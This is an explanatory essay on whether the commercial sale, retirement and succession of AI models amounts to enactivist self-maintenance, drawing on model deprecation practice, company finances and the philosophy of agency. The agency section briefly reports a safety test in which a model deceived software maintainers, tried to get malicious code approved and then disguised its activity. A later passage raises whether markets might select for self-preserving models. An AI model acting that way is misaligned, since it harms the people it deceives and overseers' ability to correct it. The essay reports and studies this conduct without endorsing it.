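# Commercial selection of AI models as a form of self-maintenance

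## What keeps an AI model in service?

Commercial selection of AI models is the process by which models continue, multiply or disappear depending on how much people use them, what customers pay for them and what investors will fund. A model stops running when nobody pays to run it, somewhat as an organism dies when it stops feeding and repairing itself. Enactivism, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that mind and purpose arise from this kind of self-maintenance, so the likeness raises the question of whether AI models, or series of models, could have purposes that nobody gave them. A separate worry, from evolutionary theory, is that a market that keeps some models and drops others may end up favouring models disposed to keep themselves running. Judging either idea requires some knowledge of how companies build, sell and withdraw models.

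### Weights, instances and lineages

The models behind chat apps such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are very large files of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights. Once training ends, the weights normally stay the same, and the developer (the organisation that trained the model) loads copies of the file onto servers. Each running copy is called an instance. A popular model has many instances running at once, so one may be answering a student's question while another corrects a program. An instance ends when its task does, and the weights are unaffected.

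People reach a model either through the developer's own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its output. A company that builds a product on the API is called an operator. The operator chooses the model, and its customers may never learn which one they are using.

A model lineage is a series in which developers build later models from earlier ones, using their weights, data, code or training methods. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*, the number in a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol gives the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting tiers of capability. GPT-6 Sol is thus a different model in the same tier. How much passes from one generation to the next varies. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained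 base model since GPT-4.5* describes an April 2026 release for which OpenAI repeated the first and most expensive stage of training, which produces the "base" model. The releases between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were presumably built on an older base and so kept some of its weights, whereas GPT-5.5 could inherit little except data, code and methods.

### From use to a successor

The process that keeps an AI model in service starts with people choosing to use it. Individuals choose an app and sometimes a model within it. Operators choose for everyone who uses their product, and OpenAI advises them to test representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, comparing output, delay and cost. Low cost has become a selling point. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the flagship version needed fewer tokens (the fragments of text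 by which developers bill) for coding work, since "every enterprise now is thinking about spend" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Use brings in money, though most users don't pay. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI has also begun to earn money from advertising in the app. Anthropic depends more visibly on large buyers. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000, and more than 1,900 of them at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A few thousand purchasing decisions inside companies therefore strongly affect what happens to a Claude model.

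Developers also learn from how people use a model. They can train on conversations where contracts and privacy settings allow it, and even where they can't, they learn from users' complaints and habits. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it, and later wrote that it had since learned more about how people use the model day to day (OpenAI, 2026).

Investors make the next decision. Developers show them revenue and, above all, revenue growth. OpenAI presented its third-quarter results on an investor call on 10 November 2026, during a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic made its case to stock market investors in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to the Indian Express, the prospectus reports net revenue retention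 of about 900 per cent, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending around $900.

Most of the money goes to computing, and developers must order much of it years before they know how many customers they will have. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of Anthropic's contracts: at least $110 billion to Amazon between 2026 and 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models, over terms running into 2029. Developers decide how to divide the same chips between serving current customers and training future models.

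In the last step, the developer trains a successor, and existing models increasingly do part of the work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Governments can also intervene at this step. Axios reported that the US administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which has since been released.

The release of a successor usually hastens the retirement of the model whose earnings helped pay for it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer, so the company retires old ones to make room for new ones. Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash* reports that OpenAI similarly wanted to concentrate on the GPT-5.2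 models that most people were already using. Popularity can delay an individual model's retirement, but over several rounds the loop sustains the lineage while replacing the models in it.

### Customers' money and investors' money

OpenAI relies much more on investors to sustain this loop than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic took in about $17 billion and lost $567 million, according to PYMNTS. On those figures, customers covered about 48% of OpenAI's operating spending and about 97% of Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because, according to the Straits Times, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

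In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 201 per cent of its revenue, the Indian Express reports. Customers' payments would have covered only about half of these costs, with nothing left for salaries. A year later, the costs were down to 55 per cent of revenue.

The usual measure of current sales is the run rate, a recent period's revenue converted to a yearly pace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months, and reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. That supersedes a much-repeated estimate by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, of close to $70 billion in annual recurring revenue in September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives $68 billion.

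Operating loss differs from cash burn, which is how fast a company uses up its reserves. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but, according to Mowshowitz, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. OpenAI's operating loss still allows a crude projection. If every quarter matched the third, the company would lose about $44 billion a year. The first instalment of its current funding round, $11 billion according to the Straits Times, would cover roughly one quarter's losses.

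Anthropic's financial risk lies further in the future. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. But it also has agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by the Indian Express, which cautions that some of the agreements are conditional. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, more than half of what Anthropic's customers paid per month in the third quarter. Anthropic can meet commitments on this scale only through continued growth or further investment. A lineage's survival therefore depends partly on present use and partly on forecasts of future use, and those forecasts can be enough to keep it going for years.

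### How a model's service ends

"Retirement" covers several different events, and the differences matter for any comparison with death.

The mildest form of withdrawal is removal from an app, which leaves the model available to operators through the API. Removal from the API is more serious, since hardly anyone outside the company can then run the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before removing a generally available model from the API and at least three months for specialised variants. Notice for previews can be as short as two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. The release dates below come from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the other dates come from OpenAI's notices and The Decoder.

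| Model | Release | Removal from ChatGPT | Removal from the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (versions of August and November 2024) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

GPT-5 had six months in the app and will have had sixteen in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 in the opposite order, first from the API and then, in June 2026, from ChatGPT. Most recently, in November 2026, four and a half months after GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI set a date for removing it from ChatGPT (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). The article also reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was already rolling out and that some users called the change painful. OpenAI's schedule of API shutdowns, with entries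 up to 10 November, had no date for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running for their own use after its API shutdown date. It also lets organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT switch selected older models back on for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

A model may also stop having descendants well before anyone switches it off. OpenAI's *Deprecations* calls models that no longer receive updates "legacy" and warns customers to expect their eventual withdrawal. When a developer trains a new base from scratch, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, its main line of models no longer builds on the old weights. Customers make their own versions of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but these versions depend on the original model.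 Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed seventeen model identifiers, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that were due to leave the API that day along with every version fine-tuned from them. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's remaining self-service customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

Deleting a model's weights is the only one of these events that nobody can reverse, provided no other copy exists. Developers that publish their weights, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can no longer ensure that every copy is deleted, because anyone may have one. For unpublished models the developer decides, and storing the weights costs very little compared with serving the model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal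 use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences it expresses, but did not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz relayed an objection that the time limit makes the models' preservation depend on Anthropic's survival, when the company could have arranged for someone else to take over the weights.

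Preserving a model makes it possible to bring it back, but does not keep it in service. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its app, and by request on the API, because many users and researchers were attached to it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation, was no longer available in the app or on the API by August 2025. In *What's an old AI model worth?*, Sloan (2025) could only narrow the price of its weights to somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million. He doubted that free models of equal ability had made it worthless, since each model has its own character and some people prefer the old one.

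Models lose the technical lead long before they reach any of these endings. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Most models thus spend nearly all their time on the market behind a better rival, and stay in service because they are cheap enough, familiar enough or already part of somebody's product.

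### Two questions about this dependence

Does depending on users, customers and investors give a model lineage purposes of its own? These would be ends it has because of what it is and does, whether or not a designer or user assigned them. The question is mainly philosophical, and the answer depends on how closely commercial selection resembles the self-maintenance of living things.

Commercial selection might favour models with self-preserving dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways because doing so keeps the model or its lineage running. Whether it does is partly an empirical question. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", according to the wire report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, but such behaviour could just as easily come from the human writing in the training data as from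 the market. A lineage could also have purposes without any of its models ever resisting replacement, and the reverse is also possible.

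## What must a system be like, on the enactivist view, to have purposes of its own?

Enactivists think we can know that organisms have purposes of their own. They argue that even a bacterium has them, because of the way it stays alive. A thermostat, by contrast, is for keeping a room at a chosen temperature only because people built it and use it for that. Nobody built hearts, yet biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood. Most regard this as convenient shorthand, since natural selection has left organisms looking as if someone had designed them. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) traces this "as-if" view to a common reading of Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but cannot know whether the purpose is really there.

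### Metabolism and need

The argument starts with the philosopher Hans Jonas, who was developing his account of organisms by the early 1950s. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, so it remains the same organism while its material changes. Jonas described organisms as "things whose existence is their own achievement". He thought this exchange gives an organism a kind of freedom, because it does not depend on any particular atoms. But the exchange also gives it needs, because it must keep finding new matter or die.

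Jonas lacked a scientific theory of how matter could organise itself in this way. Weber and Varela found one in autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela had developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components. These components continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. In a bacterium, the metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. A candle flame also depends on a constant exchange of matter, but it doesn't make the wick that holds the reaction in place, and it gradually destroys it. People must make and repair all the thermostat's parts.

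Weber and Varela hold that a system has purposes of its own if it continually produces itself. Such a system has an identity to maintain, and they call its activity "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". Things around it are then good or bad in relation to that identity. In *Mind in Life* (2007), a book-length statement of enactivism, Evan Thompson illustrates this with a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only in relation to an organism that can metabolise it. The system's purpose is also more specific than lasting as long as possible, since, as Jonas pointed out, life should never have started if permanence were all that mattered.

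Autopoiesis fits single cells best. Weber and Varela concede that an animal does not construct itself in quite the way a cell does. By 1979 Varela had already generalised the idea into what enactivists call autonomy. He found autonomy in nervous systems and immune systems, and suspected that conversations have it too.

### A test for autonomy

Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, describe how an observer could test whether a system is autonomous. The observer picks out some processes and interferes with them one at a time. Sometimes this only alters another process, which Di Paolo and Thompson call a contextual effect. For example, when someone changes a thermostat's setting, the room settles at a new temperature. At other times the second process stops altogether, as temperature control does when someone unplugs the air conditioning. The first process is then an enabling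 condition for the second, and the observer draws an arrow from the first to the second.

A set of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. A bacterium's membrane and metabolism form such a loop, because the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart and the metabolism repairs the membrane. An operationally closed system can still need things outside it, as plants need the sun, which gets nothing back from them. An observer may fail to notice the loop, but it exists wherever the observer draws the system's boundary.

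Closure alone is too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson's example is cellular automata, simple simulations in which each square of a grid changes according to the states of its neighbours. Squares in a stable pattern can hold one another in place and so form a closed network. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add the condition of precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if outside help alone could not keep it going without the network's support. Slow wear and tear does not make a process precarious, since everything material eventually wears out.

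A system is autonomous, in the enactivist sense, if it is both closed and precarious. Each of its processes tends to run down unless the others sustain it, so the system must stay active.

The thermostat meets neither condition. Its heater affects what its sensor reads, but the sensor would still work if the heater broke, so the effect is only contextual. The thermostat would also last for years switched off, so it doesn't depend on its own activity to continue existing.

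A candle flame appears to be autonomous under the literal definition. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. An enactivist could object that a flame makes nothing resembling a membrane, but this would bring back a requirement that Varela dropped in order to cover nervous systems and conversations. It seems better to accept that the flame is autonomous and conclude that purpose requires more than autonomy.

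### What adaptivity adds

*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, supplies only an all-or-nothing norm. A well-fed bacterium and a nearly starved one meet the definition of autopoiesis equally well, so nothing in the definition makes the starved one's situation worse for it. The only failure under this norm is disintegration, and once that happens, there is no bacterium left for it to be bad for. Looking for food makes sense only if a system's situation can get better or worse while it is still alive, which autopoiesis alone does not account for.

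To fill this gap, Di Paolo requires adaptivity, the capacity of a system to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings according to where they are heading. Near the limits of what it can survive, an adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards those limits from changes that take it away, and responds by slowing or reversing the dangerous ones. Robustness is not enough, because a flame may recover after a draught simply because the wax vapour is still hot enough to burn.

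Many bacteria swim in a straight line for a second or so, tumble, then set off in a new direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble and so tends to drift towards the source. It responds to better or worse conditions long before they could kill it. A candle flame doesn't register that its wax is running out. A thermostat registers and corrects departures from a target temperature, but someone else chose the target, and the thermostat remains intact if the room freezes. Of the three, only the bacterium regulates the processes on which its own existence depends.

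This last claim needs evidence, because a bacterium's metabolism might play no part in making it swim towards sugar. The swimming mechanism would then be like a thermostat inside a cell. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, swimming often does depend on metabolism, although biologists assumed for decades that the two were independent. Some species are not attracted to chemicals that excite the same sensors as a food but that they cannot metabolise. Blocking the metabolism of one food stops these bacteria from swimming towards that food but not towards others. When another food is already available, they stop swimming towards any of the attractants studied. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these patterns in a computer simulation in which metabolism influenced swimming. The enactivist example therefore fits some bacteria better than others.

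Di Paolo and Thompson call behaviour that follows such self-generated norms "sense-making" and regard it as the most basic form of cognition. They argue that a system can make sense of its surroundings without representing them internally.

### From needing to having a purpose

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the bacterium has purposes. An engine seizes up without oil, but nobody concludes that it is trying to get oil. The bacterium has machinery for getting what it needs, but a chemist could describe that machinery fully without mentioning a purpose. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, note that the language of purpose and value is usually out of place in science, and ask whether living things are different enough to justify an exception. Maturana held that living systems have no purposes and that purpose belongs to an observer's description of them. The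 two inventors of autopoiesis ended up on opposite sides of the question, which suggests that the definition alone cannot settle it.

Weber and Varela reply that we are living things before we are scientists, and that we know from our own experience what it is to want to go on living. When we watch bacteria swim away from a harmful chemical, they argue, we can recognise the same desire because, as Jonas put it, "life can only be known by life". They add that anyone who denies that purpose is real must also deny that they themselves are sentient.

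This is a good answer to somebody who thinks there are no purposes in nature, since people are part of nature and have purposes. It is much less convincing for bacteria. Our own case shows that one kind of organism, with a large brain, has purposes, but not whether it has them because of its metabolism, its brain or something else. And if we recognise purpose in bacteria because we too are alive, we have no such basis for recognising it in a machine or a company.

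Other philosophers try to explain purpose without appealing to experience. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, for example, argues that self-maintaining organisation is enough to make purpose a natural phenomenon. A rival tradition tries to explain purpose by a history of selection.

### Three conditions on agency

A system can have a purpose without acting on it, since somebody else may do so. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

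*Individuality* means that a system creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Even a clock, whose parts are physically linked, is one thing, a clock, only for people who tell the time by it. Barandiaran and colleagues take from Jonas the point that people give an artefact its identity. If every identity came from an observer, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Organisms end the regress because they keep producing their own boundaries.

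*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues define this as modulation, in which the system temporarily changes a condition under which the two interact. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects the other, so dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), under background conditions that include p. So far the relationship is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for a limited time and describes how the system changes p. When a person dives off a cliff, a few muscle movements replace standing on rock with free fall. For the bacterium, p might be how long it swims before it tumbles. Barandiaran and colleagues also considered defining the asymmetry by which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is doing something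 even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence could hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it.

*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction according to its own norms. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas planets cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. Enactivists can therefore also answer the sceptic that, although an observer may call the outcome a failure, it is one because of its effect on the bacterium's survival, whatever the observer cares about. In Jonas's words, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

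Barandiaran and colleagues use several cases to show why all three conditions are necessary.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
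| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten is perhaps the most useful case for thinking about AI. Warmth is good for the kitten by a norm that comes from its own body, but its mother keeps it warm.

### Language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. They conclude that these models don't meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet that of interactional asymmetry.

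A language model isn't an individual in the required sense because people build, run and maintain it, and nothing it does helps to produce or repair it. Its output doesn't directly affect it, since its weights stay fixed while it runs. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed series of operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

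On normativity, they argue that a model is not at risk of breaking down if it performs badly. The standard it meets comes from training, where developers use a formula called a loss function to measure how far each output is from the target. The text the model learned from also reflects the purposes of the people who wrote it. So the output can look purposeful, or "purpose-structured", as they put it, without the model having a purpose.

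Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They observe that models can find their mistakes when asked to look but never notice them unprompted. As they also describe, developers now train "reasoning" models to evaluate and revise their own work. Their main argument still holds, because a model that corrects itself is working towards a standard it got from training and, like the thermostat, is no nearer to falling apart when it fails.

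Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a program can imitate some aspects of precariousness but never fully reproduce it. Suppose a programmer gave a model an "energy" score that fell as the model worked, and shut the model down when the score reached zero. The score would fall because a rule lowered it, while the memory that stored it stayed intact. Di Paolo and Thompson leave open whether a physical machine whose processes really did sustain one another could be autonomous.

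The verdict on interactional asymmetry is the least certain. Barandiaran and Almendros consider a model essentially reactive, because a prompt starts it and it then runs until it produces the next piece of output. But it also takes in its own output as it runs, so it partly determines its own course. Developers strengthen this effect when they add long-term memory, planning and the ability to use other software. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives a strong example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 investigated the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This is hard to describe as merely reacting to a prompt, but the testers had given the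 model its goal, and its continued existence did not depend on the result.

Other definitions of agency lead to other verdicts. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for instance, requires much less of an agent, so he credits such systems with "agency without intelligence". Fourie places enactivism at the restrictive end of the range and says that it grounds agency in the biological organisation of living systems. Enactivists' favourite examples are living systems, but Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde state that their definition is not limited to living organisms, and Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that its three conditions do not mention being alive.

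Barandiaran and Almendros assess single models, together with the software that turns them into agents. One of their main reasons for denying that a model is an individual is that people outside it keep it going. If the system were instead a whole lineage, including the training, sale and use of its models, some of those people's work would be part of it. We cannot infer from their verdict whether that larger system would count as an individual.

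### Habits and encounters

Enactivists already recognise autonomous systems that are not organisms. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person's habits as a self-sustaining network within the life of the organism. Practising a habit changes the brain and body so that the habit is easier to repeat, and without practice it fades. Habits also support one another. For example, getting up early supports a morning run, and the run makes it easier to sleep at night. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, chemical precursors of living cells, through this "sensorimotor" autonomy to human autonomy.

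On this view, habits can give rise to norms that go beyond staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros use themselves as an example. They struggle to get a sentence right because doing so is part of maintaining their identity as philosophers. A habit such as smoking can even persist when it harms the body. But only a living person can practise these habits, and enactivists take the resulting norms to belong to that person. They do not treat the smoking habit as a second agent with its own aims.

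Enactivists also extend autonomy to social interaction. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced this idea in 2007, and Di Paolo and Thompson summarise it. When two people meet, their gestures, rhythms and movements may begin to sustain one another, so that what happens no longer depends only on what either person intends. For example, two people in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side. Each sidestep provokes the next, and the interaction continues although both want it to end. It is also precarious, because it stops as soon as either of them stands still.

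De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an encounter as a social interaction only if the participants, too, remain autonomous. The interaction gives them a shared form of sense-making, in which they can understand or create something that neither could have managed alone, but the participants still do the sense-making. The corridor dance keeps itself going for a few seconds, but there is no reason to think that continuing is a purpose of the dance. It cannot register that it is about to end, and Di Paolo and Thompson attribute adaptivity only to "certain autonomous systems".

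Tomczyk is more willing to accept agents larger than a single person. She asks whether groups, and combinations of people and machines, can be autonomous agents, and argues that only the enactivist concept of agency could show that they are. An AI lineage, together with the people who train, fund and use its models, would be one such combination. If its processes sustained one another in a loop, the system would be comparable to the candle flame and the corridor dance. To have purposes of its own, it would also have to register its own decline and respond, and the response would have to belong to the lineage, not just to the people who look after it as the mother looks after the kitten.

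## Does a lineage's need to earn money count as precarious self-maintenance?

Di Paolo and Thompson wrote their test for autonomy for a scientist who can interfere with one process and see what else stops. Nobody can switch off a developer's revenue as an experiment, so applying the test to an AI lineage means working out what would probably happen if a process stopped. Five processes are enough for a first graph: answering users, earning revenue, buying computing power, training successors and releasing them.

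| Process that stops | What stops as a result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users | Earning revenue | As subscriptions and contracts lapse |
| Earning revenue | Buying computing | Once reserves and investors' money run out |
| Buying computing | Answering users and training successors | As existing contracts end |
| Training successors | Releasing successors | Once every finished model is out |
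| Releasing successors | Answering users | After customers have moved to better rivals |

If all these dependencies hold, the lineage is operationally closed. The last row is the doubtful one. Answering users, earning revenue and buying computing already form a closed loop, but that loop would only keep existing models on sale. Training and releasing new models belong to the network only if new releases help keep the loop going. Otherwise releasing would enable nothing in the network, and training would not belong either, since it contributes to the loop only by producing models to release.

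A developer that stopped releasing models could go on selling the ones it had. In the first few months it might lose some customers, which is a contextual effect. After two or three years it would probably lose most of them, because rivals overtake one another so often that its models would be far behind the market. Some customers would stay because the old models were cheap or familiar, but perhaps too few to pay for the computing. If all developers stopped at once, however, this pressure would disappear and each could keep earning money from its last model. Di Paolo and Thompson allow for this, since they say that an enabling relation holds only in given circumstances. In the present market, over a period of years, the loop does seem to be closed.

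The graph leaves out power stations, chip factories and the incomes of the people who buy subscriptions. A lineage can depend on these and still be closed, just as a plant can be closed and still need sunlight. The work of the developer's employees is part of the loop, because revenue pays their salaries and training would stop without their work. A graph of processes doesn't show who carries them out, so a lineage can be closed even if people carry out nearly all of its processes.

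### Living on investors' money

For the lineage to be autonomous, its processes must also be precarious, meaning that outside help alone could not keep them going. Answering users is usually precarious, because servers use electricity and occupy expensive chips for as long as they run. Models with published weights are an exception, because other people can run them at their own expense even after the developer has gone bankrupt.

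Training is harder to judge because investors can pay for it. Someone other than customers has to fund a lineage's first model, since nobody can buy it until it exists. OpenAI still relies heavily on investors.

If a billionaire promised to fund a lineage forever, whether or not anyone used it, its training would no longer be precarious, because it would continue without the loop. Ordinary investors fund a lineage because they expect it to attract customers, and they would stop if they became convinced that it would never attract enough. Their money delays the consequences of failure but does not remove them. A chick in an egg also lives on food it did not find for itself, and its life is still precarious. But the yolk runs out after a few weeks, whereas investors can keep funding a lineage for as long as they believe the forecasts, so the need to earn money is much looser than the need to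 eat.

Di Paolo and Thompson also point out that an organism's processes are dangerous to it as well as useful. Any of them would kill the organism if it ran unchecked, and the organism survives because other processes hold it back. This fits the business well. Answering questions costs a developer money and most users pay nothing, so a sudden rise in use could ruin a company whose revenue did not keep up. Training uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Employees keep these activities in balance by setting prices, limiting free use and dividing up the chips, whereas in a cell the chemical reactions balance one another.

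### Weights do not decay

The most obvious difference from an organism is that a developer can switch a model off, store its weights for ten years and then restart it exactly as it was. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), a paper on how intelligent agents come to be individuals, explains why this matters to enactivists. Precariousness, it says, ensures that a system preserves its identity through activity, so that its identity is "not merely an inert property of the system". A file of weights keeps its identity without any activity.

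Even a model in service is idle some of the time. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the links between language models and artificial life research, observes that a language model lies dormant until a program calls it, with no thinking in the background. Agents that work for hours at a stretch have made such gaps less typical.

Living things can be dormant too. When food runs out, some bacteria turn into spores, which have almost no metabolism and can survive for years until conditions improve, and plant seeds are similar. Bacteria and plants still count as precarious. An enactivist can say that a dormant spore is not maintaining itself but is a stage in the life of something that does. A file of weights might likewise be a stage in the life of a lineage.

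The comparison is weak in one respect. A bacterium builds the spore's protective coat, and the spore itself detects nutrients and starts growing again, but a file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto a server. The file is more like a culture of bacteria in a laboratory freezer, which people preserve and revive.

Weights do not decay, which is a good reason to deny that an individual model is precarious, but a poor reason to deny that a lineage is. Precariousness is a condition of processes, and a frozen culture does nothing to keep the bacteria outside the freezer alive. Likewise, storing the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet does not keep customers or contracts, or keep training runs going. If Anthropic's business collapsed, its stored weights would survive, but its lineage of models in service would end. That end would be less final than if weights decayed, since someone with enough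 money could start again from the files.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility by studying a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a cellular automaton called the Game of Life. Which kind of fragility a system has depends on which of its aspects are part of its definition and which emerge, and so fall apart without continual upkeep. If we define a lineage by its weights, which are its most durable part, we will find little that is fragile, but if we define it as a line of models in service, its customers, revenue and computing all need upkeep.

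### What the models themselves produce

A cell makes its own parts, whereas most of what a model makes is text for other people. Maturana and Varela's term for this is allopoiesis, which the Encyclopaedia Autopoietica defines as the state of systems whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of their own organisation. A car factory is an example because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

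But making things for others can also help a thing maintain itself. A flowering plant uses sugar to make nectar, and the insects that drink it carry the plant's pollen. Similarly, a model's answer to a student brings in a subscription, which helps pay for the next model. However, a plant also makes its own leaves and roots. If models produced only answers, they would earn money for their successors, but people would still build them.

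AI models now do some of the work of building AI models. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading. People still supervise that work.

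In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) considers whether language models meet several definitions of life. He thinks they come close to meeting the autopoietic definition, because they write code and training data that developers use to train and run language models. He calls this a first step. He adds that a model has a boundary, since it is a file on a machine, but does not build it as a cell builds its membrane.

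Under Di Paolo and Thompson's stricter test, Claude's coding is a contextual effect. In early 2025 Anthropic's employees wrote nearly all the company's code and still trained new models. If Claude stopped writing code tomorrow, the work would slow down, perhaps badly, but it would presumably not stop. Claude's coding would become an enabling condition if the software grew too large for people to maintain unaided, or if the delay lost Anthropic so many customers that it could no longer pay for training. The rapid rise in both figures makes this more likely than it was a year ago. However, the percentage of code Claude writes doesn't show whether it wrote the parts that matter most for training, or who decided what those parts should do.

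Training data is a better case for closure. In distillation, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a large "teacher" model writes out worked solutions to problems, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on them. DeepSeek produced about 800,000 such examples. This kind of training could not happen without the teacher. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and the developer trains it to produce the rewritten answers. A second model, trained on the same principles, then replaces people in providing feedback for further training.

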